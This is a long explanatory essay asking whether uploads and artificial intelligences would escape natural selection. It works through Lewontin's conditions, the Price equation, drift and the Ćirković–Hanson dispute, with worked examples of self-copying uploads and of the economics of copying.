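# Does becoming post-biological imply escaping evolution?

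## What it would mean for post-biological beings to escape evolution

Post-biological beings have minds that do not run on evolved biological bodies. They include artificial intelligences and uploads, which are working copies of particular human minds running on computers. Nobody has yet made an upload, but writers on the long-term future have argued for decades about what a civilisation of post-biological beings would be like, including whether natural selection would still shape it. Natural selection changes a population when heritable differences make some members leave more descendants than others. One camp believes it is a feature of biological life and would end when biology does. The other replies that selection needs only things that vary, copy themselves and differ in success, so it would continue in any substrate (the physical material in which a mind exists, such as cells or computer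 chips).

In a hypothetical city of uploads running in a data centre, any resident can copy itself in a few minutes if it can pay for the copy's memory and processing time. Most residents see no point in doing so. A few want there to be more of them and spend their earnings on copies, who tend to share that desire. The city has no genes, no sex and no old age. Whether evolution has stopped there or sped up depends on what natural selection requires and on what we mean by escaping it.

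### The conditions for natural selection

The usual starting point is *The Units of Selection*, in which the evolutionary geneticist Richard Lewontin (1970) reduced Darwin's argument to three principles. The members of a population differ (variation), members that differ survive and reproduce at different rates (differential reproduction), and parents and offspring are correlated in how much each contributes to later generations (heredity). Lewontin wrote that a population will undergo evolutionary change while these principles hold. In *Conditions for Evolution by Natural Selection*, the philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith (2007) calls this perhaps the most commonly cited summary of the theory.

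None of the three conditions mentions DNA. Lewontin pointed out that he had specified no mechanism of inheritance, and that a population would evolve whether offspring resembled their parents because of chromosomes, other material in the cell, or culture. The history of the subject supports him. As Dan Hendrycks notes in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), people formed the theory of evolution long before they knew about DNA.

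Scarcity is not on the list either. This is more surprising, because Darwin came to his idea by reading Malthus on overpopulation, and people often picture selection as a fight over too little food. Lewontin's counterexample is two bacterial strains growing in more nutrient broth than they can use. If one strain divides faster, its share of the total rises, even though neither takes anything from the other. Likewise, if computing power were not scarce in the upload city, residents who copied themselves would become a larger share of the population while the rest lived as before.

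Fitness is the expected number of copies or descendants that a type leaves in a particular environment, and it is not a measure of worth. Lewontin describes experiments by Sol Spiegelman and his colleagues that showed selection among molecules in a test tube, with no organism present. They put a single RNA molecule into a mixture of chemical building blocks and a copying enzyme. The enzyme made occasional mistakes, and under some conditions the mutant molecules were copied faster than the original and took over. In the presence of a chemical that inhibits copying, the original RNA took 4.1 minutes to double and a resistant mutant took 2.0. Without the inhibitor, both doubled every minute, so the mutant had no advantage.

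Lewontin was more careful about this generality than some who cite him. He wrote that any entities with variation, reproduction and heritability "may evolve", and in the same pages he complained that biologists had almost no direct evidence of selection on most units other than the individual organism. In the chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection*, Godfrey-Smith likewise takes a later version of Lewontin's principles, from 1985, to mean that if a population meets the conditions, its traits can be expected to evolve. Whether a society of uploads would meet those conditions is a factual question that the principles don't answer.

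### Universal Darwinism and substrate neutrality

In *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* (1995), the philosopher Daniel Dennett explains why natural selection should not depend on material. He treats it as an algorithm, a formal procedure of simple steps that reliably produces a certain sort of result. Algorithms have what he calls substrate neutrality. Long division works equally well in pencil, ink or skywriting because its power comes from its logical structure, and the materials matter only in allowing someone to carry out the steps. Dennett then gives his own version of the three conditions (variation, replication, and differences in the number of copies that depend on how an element's features interact with its environment) and notes that they do not involve organic molecules, nutrition or life. By this standard, selection can happen in a data centre as well as in a pond, and experimenters have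 watched populations of self-copying programs evolve.

Substrate neutrality implies only that selection could operate among uploads. How fast it would go and what it would produce depend on how much variation there is, how faithfully it is inherited and how large the differences in fitness are, and a change of substrate might alter all of these. Dennett himself thinks most controversies about Darwinism are about how powerful particular evolutionary processes are and what they could do in the time available.

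The phrase "universal Darwinism" comes from the biologist Richard Dawkins, who has defended two claims that readers often confuse. One is about replicators, which are things that get copied and whose features affect how many copies there are. In a passage from *The Selfish Gene* (1976) that Dennett quotes, Dawkins calls DNA the replicator that happens to prevail on this planet. He says that if there are others, then given certain further conditions they will "almost inevitably tend to become the basis for an evolutionary process". He still held this view in *This Is My Vision Of "Life"*, a talk Edge published in 2015, where he said that coded information able to copy itself could be the basis for Darwinian selection wherever in the universe it arises.

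The other claim, the thesis of Dawkins's 1983 essay "Universal Darwinism", is that only Darwinian selection could, even in principle, explain adaptive complexity, such as the intricate fit between an eye or a wing and its use. The psychologist Gary Cziko, in the *Universal Selection Theory* chapter of *Without Miracles*, concludes that we would have very good reason to suppose that life on other planets had also evolved by natural selection. Biologists and philosophers have not settled whether selection is the only possible explanation. The philosopher of science Tim Lewens (2021), in the talk *Universal Darwinism: A Health Check at Forty*, called this a live issue.

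The 1983 thesis matters less for the upload city than its title suggests, because it is about where complex design originally comes from. An upload gets its complexity from a human brain, and an artificial intelligence gets much of its own from engineers. Someone could accept all of Dawkins's essay and still believe that selection has no further role once it has produced the first minds capable of design. The claim about replicators does bear on what happens next, but even there Dawkins has urged caution. The blog post *Richard Dawkins warns about Universal Darwinism* (2014) reproduces part of a 2008 *Guardian* article in which he says that Darwin's theory applies to much beyond organic life, but objects to "the uncritical dragging of some garbled version of natural selection" into every field of discussion. He gives the "fittest" firms in a market as an example of where to be careful.

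One way to be careful is to specify what is supposed to be replicating. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Units and Levels of Selection* describes a distinction between replicators and interactors. An interactor meets the environment as a cohesive whole, and this causes some replicators to be copied more than others. In animals, the usual example of a replicator is the gene, and the usual example of an interactor is the body. In the upload city, the replicator would be the stored pattern that the computer copies, and the interactor would be the running mind that earns money, rents memory and decides whether to have a copy made.

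### The Price equation

The Price equation, which the population geneticist George Price published in the early 1970s, measures how strong selection is and what might offset it, which the three conditions do not. Kenneth Harris's *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs* (2026) gives a short derivation for a population of any number of types.

Suppose that type i makes up a share xᵢ of the population and has fitness fᵢ, and that the mean fitness of the whole population is F. Let z be any trait that one can put a number on, with the value zᵢ in type i. After one round of reproduction the descendants of type i make up a share sᵢ = xᵢfᵢ/F, which is the old share scaled up or down by how the type's fitness compares with the average. Descendants may differ from their parents, so let zᵢ′ be the average value of the trait among the descendants of type i. The new mean of the trait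 is the sum of all the sᵢzᵢ′. Subtracting the old mean and rearranging gives:

change in mean z = Cov(f, z)/F + Σ sᵢ(zᵢ′ − zᵢ)

Cov(f, z) is the covariance of fitness and the trait across the population, which is positive when types with more of the trait leave more descendants. This first part is the selection term. The second part, the transmission term (Harris calls it the mutation term), measures how much descendants differ on average from their parents, whatever the cause. The population's average for the trait changes because some types out-reproduce others, because offspring differ from their parents, or both.

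Suppose 90 of the city's first 100 residents are abstainers, who decline to turn resources into copies of themselves, and 10 are expansionists, who do so. An abstainer only keeps itself running, so it accounts for one resident in the next generation and has fitness 1. An expansionist keeps itself running and adds one copy, so it has fitness 2. Mean fitness is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 2 = 1.10. A generation later, the city has 90 abstainers and 20 expansionists. The expansionists' share has risen from 0.10 to 20/110, or 0.18, and mean fitness has risen to 1.18.

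The equation gives the same result if the trait z is fitness itself. The covariance of fitness with itself is its variance, here 0.9 × (1 − 1.1)² + 0.1 × (2 − 1.1)² = 0.09. Dividing by the mean fitness of 1.10 gives 0.082, the rise in mean fitness from 1.10 to 1.18. Copying is exact in this example, so the transmission term is zero. Harris uses the same step to derive the statistician Ronald Fisher's result that, without mutation, mean fitness increases by the variance in fitness divided by the mean. A variance is never negative, so under this condition mean fitness cannot fall. If nothing interferes, the city will be 99 per cent expansionist after ten generations. It will still have its 90 abstainers, but they will be a smaller share of the population.

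The selection term is zero if residents do not vary. A city of only abstainers, or only expansionists, has no variance in fitness. The term is also zero if residents differ but their fitness does not. If a rule allowed every resident exactly one copy a year and everyone made one, expansionists would still want more, but the covariance between that wish and the number of copies would be zero.

A failure of heredity leaves the selection term unchanged and alters the transmission term instead. Suppose the expansionist taste is not passed on, so that one resident in ten has it after each round, whatever their predecessors were like. The selection term is still +0.082, but the transmission term is −0.082, so the two cancel and mean fitness stays at 1.10.

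Partial failures can have the same effect. If 45 per cent of the expansionists' successors lose the taste for expansion in each generation, the expansionist share rises from 10 per cent to 18 and falls back to 10 every time. The city meets all of Lewontin's conditions, fitness is heritable to a degree, and selection always favours expansionists, yet the make-up of the population never changes. Lewontin's statement that a population meeting the conditions will change is therefore a little too strong. A post-biological society could also look stable from outside while selection was still acting on it, if another process cancelled selection's effect.

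### Selection and drift

A population can also change without selection. Biologists use the word "drift" for change that is due to chance rather than to differences in fitness. Dennett illustrates the difference by comparing two kinds of tournament. If 1,024 people enter a knockout coin-tossing competition, one of them is certain to win ten tosses in a row, but that gives no reason to expect the winner to do well at the next toss. In a tennis tournament, by contrast, the players who reach the later rounds tend to be people who would win again. Real contests mix luck and skill in varying proportions. Bumpy courts would increase the proportion of luck, but more of the better players would still tend to reach the late rounds.

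In the city with the one-copy rule, a fire in the data centre might destroy eight of the ten expansionists and none of the abstainers. If chance determined which machines burned, this is drift. If the expansionists had crowded on to cheap, badly cooled machines to afford more copies, then their taste for copying contributed to their deaths, and the fire selected against it. An observer could not tell which had happened from the number of survivors alone. Harris's model leaves out chance by treating shares as exact proportions. If the Price equation were applied to the actual numbers of survivors in a small population, its covariance term would include chance associations as well as real differences in fitness.

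A society can change through drift even when all its members are equally fit. In a city where new copies replace deleted beings one for one, copying is exact and no type has an advantage, a type that starts as a tenth of the population has a one-in-ten chance of eventually becoming all of it. Ordinary definitions of evolution include drift. The forum post *Machine Evolution*, for example, uses a Wikipedia definition that lists both natural selection and genetic drift as evolutionary processes. By that definition, beings who had ended selection would still be evolving through drift.

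### Four senses of escape

"Escaping evolution" can mean at least four things, and the city of uploads comes out differently on each.

The least demanding sense of escaping evolution is that genetic change ends. Uploads meet it almost by definition, since they have no working genome and mutations in DNA no longer affect who they are or how many of them there are. This leaves largely open whether they are still subject to selection, because Lewontin's conditions don't require genes.

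Escaping evolution could also mean losing the motives it gave us, but this would not stop selection in the present. Selection among our ancestors produced human appetites for food, sex, status and children, and a person might look forward to being rid of some of them. An upload, as a copy of a human mind, would start with all of them but might be able to edit them afterwards. An artificial intelligence might never have had them. A resident who edits out every wish for descendants becomes an abstainer. If other residents keep the wish, the city then has the kind of variation on which selection acts.

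The claim that selection ends is much stronger. It requires the selection term to be zero, or close to it, for every heritable trait that matters, and to stay there. For that to happen, the beings must all be alike in the relevant respects, or their differences must not affect how many successors they leave, or they must pass none of those differences on. Moving from biological cells to computer chips does not guarantee any of these conditions.

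Finally, escaping evolution could mean controlling the direction of selection. Dachshunds have short legs because breeders wanted them, and Dennett counts such artificial selection as a special case within evolutionary theory, one in which somebody did have the goal in mind. We can call this breeder selection, in contrast to open selection, in which variants reproduce without anyone's permission and the environment determines which of them last. Harris's model of self-designing AIs is a case of breeder selection, since humans set each program's fitness by deciding how much computing power its descendants get. But the humans do not choose what descendants the program designs. In the Price equation, their decisions determine the fitnesses, while the programs determine how far descendants differ from their parents. Controlling selection therefore gives only partial control over how the population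 changes.

Much of the disagreement about post-biological evolution is between people who are answering different questions. When the astrophysicist Milan Ćirković denies that natural selection persists in post-biological civilisations, and Hendrycks predicts that it will shape artificial intelligences, they seem to contradict each other. Someone who says that uploads would be free of evolution because they could rewrite their own desires contradicts neither. The fact that people will decide which AI systems get built doesn't settle the dispute between Ćirković and Hendrycks, since breeders decide which dogs have puppies and dogs still evolve. Controlling reproduction, which some people think is the only way to end selection, can either stop selection or steer it. A city council that gave every resident an equal ration of copies, and made sure that everyone used it, would bring the selection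 term to zero. If it gave extra copies to the residents it most admired, selection would continue in the direction the council chose, and any heritable ability to win the council's admiration would spread.

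## The view that natural selection ends with biology

Two of the biologists who did most to establish the power of natural selection expected humans to leave it behind. Edward O. Wilson founded sociobiology, the study of the biological basis of social behaviour. Pearce (2012) opens *The Biointelligence Explosion* with a passage in which Wilson wrote that our species "is about to decommission natural selection" and would soon have to decide what it wished to become. According to *Against the Empire* (Ćirković 2008), Julian Huxley, who helped to unite Darwin's theory with genetics, thought that natural selection would have no role once humans began to remake themselves, and that cultural and technological mechanisms would dominate instead.

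*Against the Empire* contains a much fuller argument for the view, although its main subject is the search for extraterrestrial intelligence. Ćirković wants to explain why we see no sign of other civilisations in a galaxy old enough for one of them to have colonised it, a puzzle known as Fermi's paradox. He argues that advanced civilisations usually stay small, because the urge to expand is biological and disappears when they become post-biological.

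### From evolved drives to the end of expansion

Ćirković and most of the transhumanists and futurists he criticises generally accept that natural selection explains why humans spread over the Earth. A species that fills every available niche is more likely to survive and faces less competition, so selection favoured a disposition to spread, along with the desire to have many children and protect infants. Post-biological beings, he argues, would have no infants to protect and no genes to pass on, and could copy themselves so easily that words like "parenthood" and "kin" would change their meaning. He concludes that without the circumstances that favoured them, these drives would become marginal or disappear, and the expansion they had caused would stop. He finds it odd that writers who give an evolutionary explanation of human conquest expect uploads to go on conquering, and he describes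 their picture of the future as "new means toward old ends".

This view is a good objection to the common inference that post-biological minds would spread because life on Earth always has. If evolved drives explain why life has spread, its spread is no evidence that minds without those drives would do the same.

It is less clear that the drives would disappear. Our ancestors evolved a taste for sugar when it was scarce, and we still have that taste now that sugar is plentiful. Uploads would start with human drives too, so the argument works better for artificial intelligences that never had them.

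Expansion might also continue without them. Ćirković considers a few other motives and dismisses them. He expects molecular nanotechnology to use resources so efficiently that civilisations would have no economic need for empires, and he thinks religious fervour and feelings of moral superiority are unlikely to matter. He says little about insurance against disaster, because he defines an advanced civilisation as one that is already immune to most threats to its existence. Ivliev (2026), in *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter*, argues that a machine civilisation with no interest in conquest would still have reason to send small probes to other stars, as observatories and as backups of its knowledge. He estimates that a ten-kilogram probe travelling at one per cent of the speed of light has a kinetic energy of about 12.5 gigawatt-hours, which a square kilometre of solar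 collectors in space could supply within hours. This leaves out losses at launch and the energy needed to slow down on arrival, but even a million times as much energy would be a small amount for a civilisation that used most of its star's output.

### The empire-state and the city-state

Ćirković contrasts two deliberately simplified models of an advanced civilisation. An "empire-state" meets no hard limits to growth. It spreads from star to star and its population keeps rising until it uses the energy of a whole galaxy, which makes it a Type III civilisation on Kardashev's scale of energy use. A "city-state" faces hard limits and imposes others on itself. It stays in or near its home planetary system, fetches resources from outside if it needs them, and concentrates on using its resources more efficiently, above all in computation. Ćirković expects real civilisations to be mixtures, but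 closer to the city-state.

One of his reasons is latency, the delay in sending signals. A civilisation that mainly computes needs its parts to exchange results, but light takes hours to cross the solar system, more than four years to reach the nearest star and about 100,000 years to cross the galaxy. Limited bandwidth and noise make the exchange harder still, so growth beyond a certain size makes the civilisation less efficient. This is a sound reason to stay compact if the civilisation wants to remain a single working unit. But the delay doesn't hinder a copy that leaves for another star and never communicates with the original, and that copy and its successors still count as descendants.

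Expansion also wastes resources, especially if colonists have to fight for them. Ćirković cites the economist Robin Hanson's scenario of "burning the cosmic commons", in which an advancing front of industry leaves exhausted space behind it. Ćirković calls this almost a reductio ad absurdum of expansionism, and expects civilisations to commit themselves early to something better. However, a race to expand that is wasteful for a civilisation as a whole may still benefit particular lineages (beings together with all their descendants or successor designs), just as one boat's owner can profit from another day's fishing while the fishery declines. Somebody would therefore have to enforce the commitment. Ćirković comes close to admitting this when he mentions a suggestion that efficient city-states might contain would-be empire-builders in their neighbourhood, which assumes that some beings would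 still want to expand.

His third reason is that an efficient civilisation could live on local energy resources for a very long time. Some astronomers have argued that the death of its sun would eventually force any civilisation to migrate. Ćirković replies that fusion turns less than one per cent of a star's mass into usable energy, and that the gravitational field of the remnant (a white dwarf, neutron star or black hole) offers at least ten times as much. He quotes the astronomer Martin Beech, who thought that a civilisation able to re-engineer its star would explore "by choice rather than by necessitated practicality". Beech may well be right, but selection can favour a choice to leave and multiply as long as successors inherit the preference.

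If the old drives are gone, something else has to motivate all this optimising. Ćirković proposes the "Intelligence Principle" of the historian of science Steven Dick, which holds that the central driving force of cultural evolution is the maintenance, improvement and perpetuation of knowledge and intelligence, and that "to the extent intelligence can be improved, it will be improved". Dick's defence of the principle, in a chapter of the NASA volume *Cosmos and Culture* (2009), makes it an awkward choice for someone who thinks selection is over. He points out that greater intelligence allowed *Homo sapiens* to out-compete other hominid species, and says that the same will hold in cultural evolution. Knowledge, he writes, has "survival value, or selective advantage", and a society that passed up the chance to become more intelligent would do so at its peril. Dick does think that mind gives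 cultural evolution a goal, and he concedes that nobody has a widely accepted theory of how it works. But he expects intelligence to keep rising partly because of selection among societies, in which those that neglect it lose out to others.

Ćirković also appeals to astronomical evidence. The median Earth-like planet in the Milky Way is about 1.8 billion years older than Earth, so if civilisations are common, many have had ample time to build empires. Astronomers have not found any, in our galaxy or in others. City-states would be much harder to detect, because an efficient civilisation leaks little energy. Ćirković grants that this is not conclusive, and an obvious alternative explanation is that there are no other civilisations. Ivliev infers from the same lack of detections that no old civilisation within reach of us ever developed self-sustaining machine industry in space. The lack of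 detections is evidence against galactic empires, but we can learn very little from it about whether selection has stopped inside other civilisations, since they may not exist.

### The uploads of *Diaspora*

*Against the Empire* addresses natural selection most directly when it discusses Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which uploaded minds live in virtual cities. Ćirković lists what their world lacks: a genetic heritage to pass on, a truly threatening environment, any need to keep biologically determined sexual characteristics, competition between organisms, kin selection, pressure on ecological boundaries and minimal viable populations. Copying a mind takes few resources, and copies can travel between galaxies and later merge back together if they are willing.

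Several of these absences would not weaken selection. Lewontin's conditions do not include sex. A minimal viable population is the smallest number of organisms that can sustain a species. If a single upload can found a colony, colonising is easier than it was for animals.

Kin selection favours helping relatives because they carry copies of the same genes. The biologist W. D. Hamilton's rule is that it favours an act of help when the benefit to the recipient, multiplied by the relatedness of recipient and helper, exceeds the loss to the helper. Relatedness is a half between full siblings and one between exact copies. A disposition to help one's own copies should therefore spread more easily among uploads than a disposition to help full siblings did among humans.

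Egan's citizens inherit traits, though not through DNA. *Orphanogenesis* (Egan, 1997), an excerpt from the novel, describes how one of the cities makes new minds. Each citizen born there grows from a "mind seed", a string of a billion short instruction codes that Egan compares to a digital genome. The city's founders translated the first seeds from human DNA. A child may have one, two or twenty parents, and takes after them partly by design and partly by chance. Occasionally the software that creates citizens makes one with no parents, and sets a thousand untested codes in its seed at random to find out what they do. It monitors the developing mind and is ready to stop the process at the first sign of dysfunction. So the city has variation and inheritance, and its software, on instructions from the citizens, screens out harmful variants before birth, which is a mild form of breeder selection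 for sanity.

A safe environment and a lack of competition would matter more, because they would remove many of the usual reasons why some beings survive and others do not. But they would not equalise reproduction, as Lewontin's two bacterial strains in surplus broth show. Ćirković also assumes this safety and plenty without arguing for them. They are features of a fictional society he chose as an illustration. He says that copying takes little there "apart from some very general energy requirements" and that the galaxy is large. The novel contains one great external threat, a galactic catastrophe, but he sets it aside as a dramatic device with no basis in astrophysics.

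The energy requirements deserve more attention than this. Egan puts his city in a lattice of molecular switches two hundred metres under the Siberian tundra, and any such machine can run only so many minds. A population that doubled every year would grow about a thousandfold in ten years and a trillionfold in forty. Ten times as much energy, the gain that Ćirković expects from stellar remnants, would sustain that growth for only a little over three more years. Easy copying therefore tends to produce scarcity unless everyone holds back. Ćirković's preferred model even depends on scarcity, since hard limits are what force a city-state to optimise. Yet he describes the uploads of *Diaspora* as "expanding freely", and he can't rely on both hard limits and free expansion to show that competition would end.

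### What follows about selection

Most of the argument in *Against the Empire* is about motives. Ćirković begins with the drives that led humans to expand, claims that they would lapse, and infers that expansion would lapse too. Even if every step were right, it would not follow that natural selection had stopped. Selection produced those drives, but it can continue without them, and it can act on things that have no desires at all. Spiegelman's RNA molecules had no desire for descendants, yet the ones that copied faster still took over. An upload that copies itself only to meet a deadline, and then keeps the copies running, has as many descendants as one that makes the same number of copies out of love of family. If the copies inherit the habit of copying themselves to meet deadlines, the habit will spread.

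The reverse is also possible. Under the one-copy rule, expansionists kept their motives while selection on those motives was zero. Whether beings have Darwinian motives is therefore a separate question from whether they are subject to Darwinian selection.

Even a few exceptions could matter, because selection depends on how well each type does as well as on how common it is at the start. Ćirković's conclusions are about the typical civilisation, and he says that "most if not all" of the motivation for empire would evaporate. A small minority inclined to copy themselves might still become common, if Hanson is right to reply in *Theories Of Unnatural Selection* that rapid competition and selection will continue after biology as we know it is over.

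Ćirković's own claim about mechanisms is more modest than the view that natural selection ends with biology. He writes that it seems logically possible for some other mechanism of evolutionary change, such as Lamarckian inheritance or genetic drift, to dominate and lead to different behaviour. In an earlier paper, *Galactic Gradients, Postbiological Evolution and the Apparent Failure of SETI* (2006), he and Robert Bradbury expected post-biological beings to keep evolving, but to shift from a Darwinian mode to one they called "aggregative".

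Lamarckian inheritance is the passing on of traits that parents acquired during their lives. Uploads would have it automatically, because a copy of a running mind includes everything the mind has learned. But Lewontin's conditions require only that offspring resemble their parents, however the parents got their traits. An upload who learns to like copying at forty and then makes ten copies who also like it contributes to selection just as one born that way would. Acquired changes could outweigh selection if they were large and worked against it, for example if most new copies soon lost interest in reproducing, but Ćirković gives no reason to expect this.

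Drift would be a real alternative, since it is what remains when differences in fitness do not matter. *The end of selection as a driver of human evolution* (2022) makes a similar prediction for humans with ordinary bodies, that cultural, scientific and medical progress will lead to chance increasingly driving our evolution, with selection playing only a minimal part. Medicine does reduce differences in survival, but people still differ in how many children they have.

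A large population would further limit drift among uploads. As a rule of thumb, chance outweighs selection only when the proportional difference in fitness between two types is smaller than one divided by the population size. Ćirković mentions the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that a posthuman society might contain about a trillion persons. If they all belonged to one population, drift would dominate only where copying rates differed by less than about one part in a trillion. Small isolated colonies or frequent disasters would give chance more influence. Ćirković also allows for a civilisation that consists of a single "hive mind", which would have no separate members for selection to act on.

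### Ćirković's later papers

Ćirković has not withdrawn the view. In *Post-postbiological evolution?* (2018), he asks what might follow the post-biological stage and predicts that in many scenarios civilisation will merge back into the natural universe until nobody can tell the products of culture from their surroundings. In the abstract, he retracts nothing about the post-biological stage itself.

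Ćirković repeats the 2008 argument more forcefully in *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity*, a reply to the philosopher Torres, who had argued in 2018 that settling space would produce many diverging species and endless war between them. He answers that the suppression of biological imperatives is the "very essence" of post-biological evolution. In 2008 he had called it logically possible that another mechanism would take over from natural selection, but he now says that anyone who discusses post-biological evolution has to argue that the "baggage of natural selection will be left behind". If this is a matter of definition, we cannot use it to predict what uploads would do, because uploads that went on competing would not count as post-biological in his sense.

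His attitude to expansion, on the other hand, has changed a good deal since *Against the Empire*. He now defends space colonisation as the best hope for long-term survival. One of his reasons is that if humans stay at home, some other species will take the resources and fill the universe with its own values.

Elsewhere in the reply, Ćirković goes further, discussing Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", the claim that a mind of almost any intelligence could have almost any goal. The usual example is a paperclip maximiser, an artificial intelligence that cares only about making paper clips. Ćirković accepts that such a thing could exist but denies that all goals would be equally common. He imagines a rival that cares only about making spaceships. He argues that, given the same starting resources, the spaceship maximiser would win any realistic conflict and would be far likelier to leave progeny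 with the same values, while the relative frequency of paperclip maximisers would fall to zero. The machines in this example meet Lewontin's three conditions, because they differ in their goals, pass those goals on to their progeny, and leave more or fewer progeny depending on which goals they have.

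## The view that selection continues on any substrate

Robin Hanson answered *Against the Empire* the same year in *Biting Evolution Bullets* (2008), a post on the blog Overcoming Bias. He wrote that "there can be genes without DNA, and selection pressure without violence or great expense". Ćirković had used the uploads in *Diaspora* as an example, and Hanson replied that Egan's not writing about selection in that world does not even remotely suggest that there would be none.

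The post's title borrows a distinction from the computer scientist Scott Aaronson between bullet-biters, who accept the uncomfortable implications of a well-supported theory, and bullet-dodgers, who look for a way round them. Hanson calls Ćirković's argument a dodge because Ćirković suggests that Lamarckian inheritance or drift might take over from natural selection but doesn't calculate what either would produce. Ćirković expects civilisations to stay compact because central computing is efficient, but Hanson knows of no calculation in which selection favours beings who care about that efficiency.

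The complaint is fair, although Hanson is only modestly confident in his own calculations. He had just published an essay on how our descendants might colonise space over the next million years, and he gave at least a five per cent chance that its assumptions would apply well to at least five per cent of them. That estimate covers all the essay's assumptions about space travel, and the claim that selection would continue among uploads needs far fewer assumptions.

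Another contributor to the blog followed with *Transcend Or Die*, which makes the same point more bluntly. It compares beings that give up expansion to people who commit suicide, because they remove themselves without changing how the others behave: "All they've done is to select against themselves." The post uses "post-biological" for anyone who has given up the drive to expand, whatever they are made of, so an upload that keeps multiplying would not count. It predicts that if 99 per cent of a species became post-biological in this sense, they would be a one per cent minority before many years had passed.

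### How quickly a minority takes over

We can check that prediction with a population of 99 abstainers and one expansionist. The number of abstainers stays constant, while the expansionist and its copies double in number every period.

| Doublings | Abstainers | Expansionists | Expansionist share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 1% |
| 6 | 99 | 64 | 39% |
| 7 | 99 | 128 | 56% |
| 10 | 99 | 1,024 | 91% |
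| 13 | 99 | 8,192 | 98.8% |
| 14 | 99 | 16,384 | 99.4% |

The two types are equal in number when 2ⁿ = 99, after 6.6 doublings. Expansionists make up 99 per cent of the population when they number 9,801, or 99 for every abstainer, which takes 13.3 doublings. This is twice as many doublings because the ratio of expansionists to abstainers has to rise 99-fold to get from 1:99 to 1:1, and 99-fold again to reach 99:1.

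If the rest of the population stays constant, the time a growing type takes to go from one per cent to 99 per cent of the total depends on its doubling time. An upload that copied itself once a month would need a little over a year. The Hutterites, a religious group in the United States that Hanson once mentioned, averaged nine children per family for a century. If all those children survived and had families of the same size, such a group would need about six generations. When both types grow, the time depends on the difference between their growth rates. If expansionists grew by five per cent a year and everyone else by four, the same change would take about 960 years.

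*Transcend Or Die* calculates that if a campaign of persuasion or killing removes 99 per cent of the expansionists, the remaining one per cent can regain their old numbers by multiplying a hundredfold, which takes 6.64 doublings. The post concludes that such a campaign has to be completely successful. This is true of a single campaign, but continuous policing can succeed with a lower rate of detection. If the police remove 60 per cent of the expansionists after each doubling, 100 of them become 200 and then 80, so their numbers shrink over time. If the police remove only 40 per cent, 100 become 120, and the takeover is slower but still happens. The police have to catch more than half in every doubling period, for as long as new expansionists keep appearing.

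The table also assumes that every copy of an expansionist is an expansionist, that nobody restricts copying and that resources are unlimited. The last assumption fails first. In a data centre with room for 1,000 minds, the expansionists would have to stop at 901, or 90 per cent. They could reach 99 per cent only if there were room for 9,900 minds. Moving into space would postpone the limit without removing it. Nothing travels faster than light, so the volume a lineage can reach grows at most with the cube of time, and a population that keeps doubling must eventually outgrow it.

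All 99 abstainers are still running in the last row of the table. Their share has fallen below one per cent, so selection has acted, but no abstainer has died or lost anything it had. A falling share leads to extinction only if something else happens, such as competition for a resource that both types need. Mosquitoes multiply much faster than elephants but have not driven them out, partly because the two eat different things. Uploads of both types would need the same memory, processing time and electricity. Abstainers who owned their places in the data centre could stay when it filled up, but if they rented, they would be bidding against 901 expansionists who wanted room for more copies.

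### Copying and the fall of wages

Hanson's economic argument is older than his dispute with Ćirković. In *If Uploads Come First* (1994), he imagined that people would learn to copy brains before they could build human-level artificial intelligence from scratch. Artificial intelligence has since advanced far faster than uploading, but much of the argument applies to any software worker that can earn more than it costs to run.

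His example is an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She might well agree if she thinks the copy's life would be worth living, which it would be if its wages covered some minimum standard of living. If wages are well above that minimum, the copy can even borrow the cost of its hardware and repay it from its earnings. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until wages have fallen to her minimum.

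Most lawyers might refuse to reason like this, but Hanson argues that a few who accept it are enough, as long as there are too many of them to collude to keep wages high. Pay for contract law then falls to near the lowest wage that any of these uploads will accept. Copies of one woman make up a large fraction of the profession, and many of the previous lawyers lose their jobs even though there are more lawyers than ever.

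Human parents have no such effect on wages, because children take decades to raise and train. An upload's copy can start work at once, so the number of uploads could grow as fast as factories could make hardware for them. Suppose the upload population doubled every month and the economy doubled every three months. After a year there would be 4,096 times as many uploads but only 16 times as much income, so income per head would be 1/256 of what it was. Copying would stop before then, because a worker who started on 50,000 dollars a year would be down to 5,000 after about five months, which might barely pay for the hardware.

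Hanson returned to the subject in his book *The Age of Em*, in which an "em" (short for emulation) is an upload. He told Gizmodo that once factories can turn out suitable computers quickly, pay in any occupation will sink until it covers little more than an em's hardware and running costs and its share of the training bill, which all the trained copies split between them. Employers would also have to offer enough on top for at least two productive ems to want the job.

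Small differences between workers matter far more when wages are near this floor. Suppose the hardware for one upload costs 5,000 dollars a year. Training a bookkeeper costs 100,000 dollars, but divided among a thousand copies this is 100 dollars each, which is small enough to ignore. Ada can prepare 100 sets of accounts a year and Ben can prepare 95. Cleo is as fast as Ada, but won't make copies unless each will have 2,000 dollars a year to spend on its own pleasures. While clients pay 500 dollars a set, all three live well, and Ben earns 47,500 dollars to Ada's 50,000. As copies multiply, the price falls. Cleo stops copying when it drops below 70 dollars and Ben when it drops below about 53, but Ada can continue until it reaches 50. At that price Ben earns 4,750 dollars and cannot pay for his hardware, so a five per cent difference in speed is enough to remove every copy of him from bookkeeping.

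Hanson expects selection among uploads to favour the values that give a lineage the highest long-term return on its investments, including investments in skills and even in leisure, because uploads have to buy their copies. He expects the uploads most eager to copy themselves to lose out in the long run, along with those too reluctant to do so. He thinks selection would also favour people who do not much mind the end of one copy. Such a person would fund a copy that will probably go bankrupt but might earn a fortune, and would see the end of a failed copy as little worse than forgetting a drunken evening.

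To last, a lineage would still have to be careful with its total wealth. If a venture has an even chance of tripling the money invested or losing all of it, a lineage that staked everything on such ventures ten times in a row would have one chance in 1,024 of surviving, although its expected wealth would rise by half each time. A lineage that staked a quarter of its wealth each time would multiply its total by either 1.5 or 0.75, and would typically grow by about six per cent a round. Over many rounds, the cautious lineage would almost certainly end up with more copies, even though the reckless one has the higher expected number.

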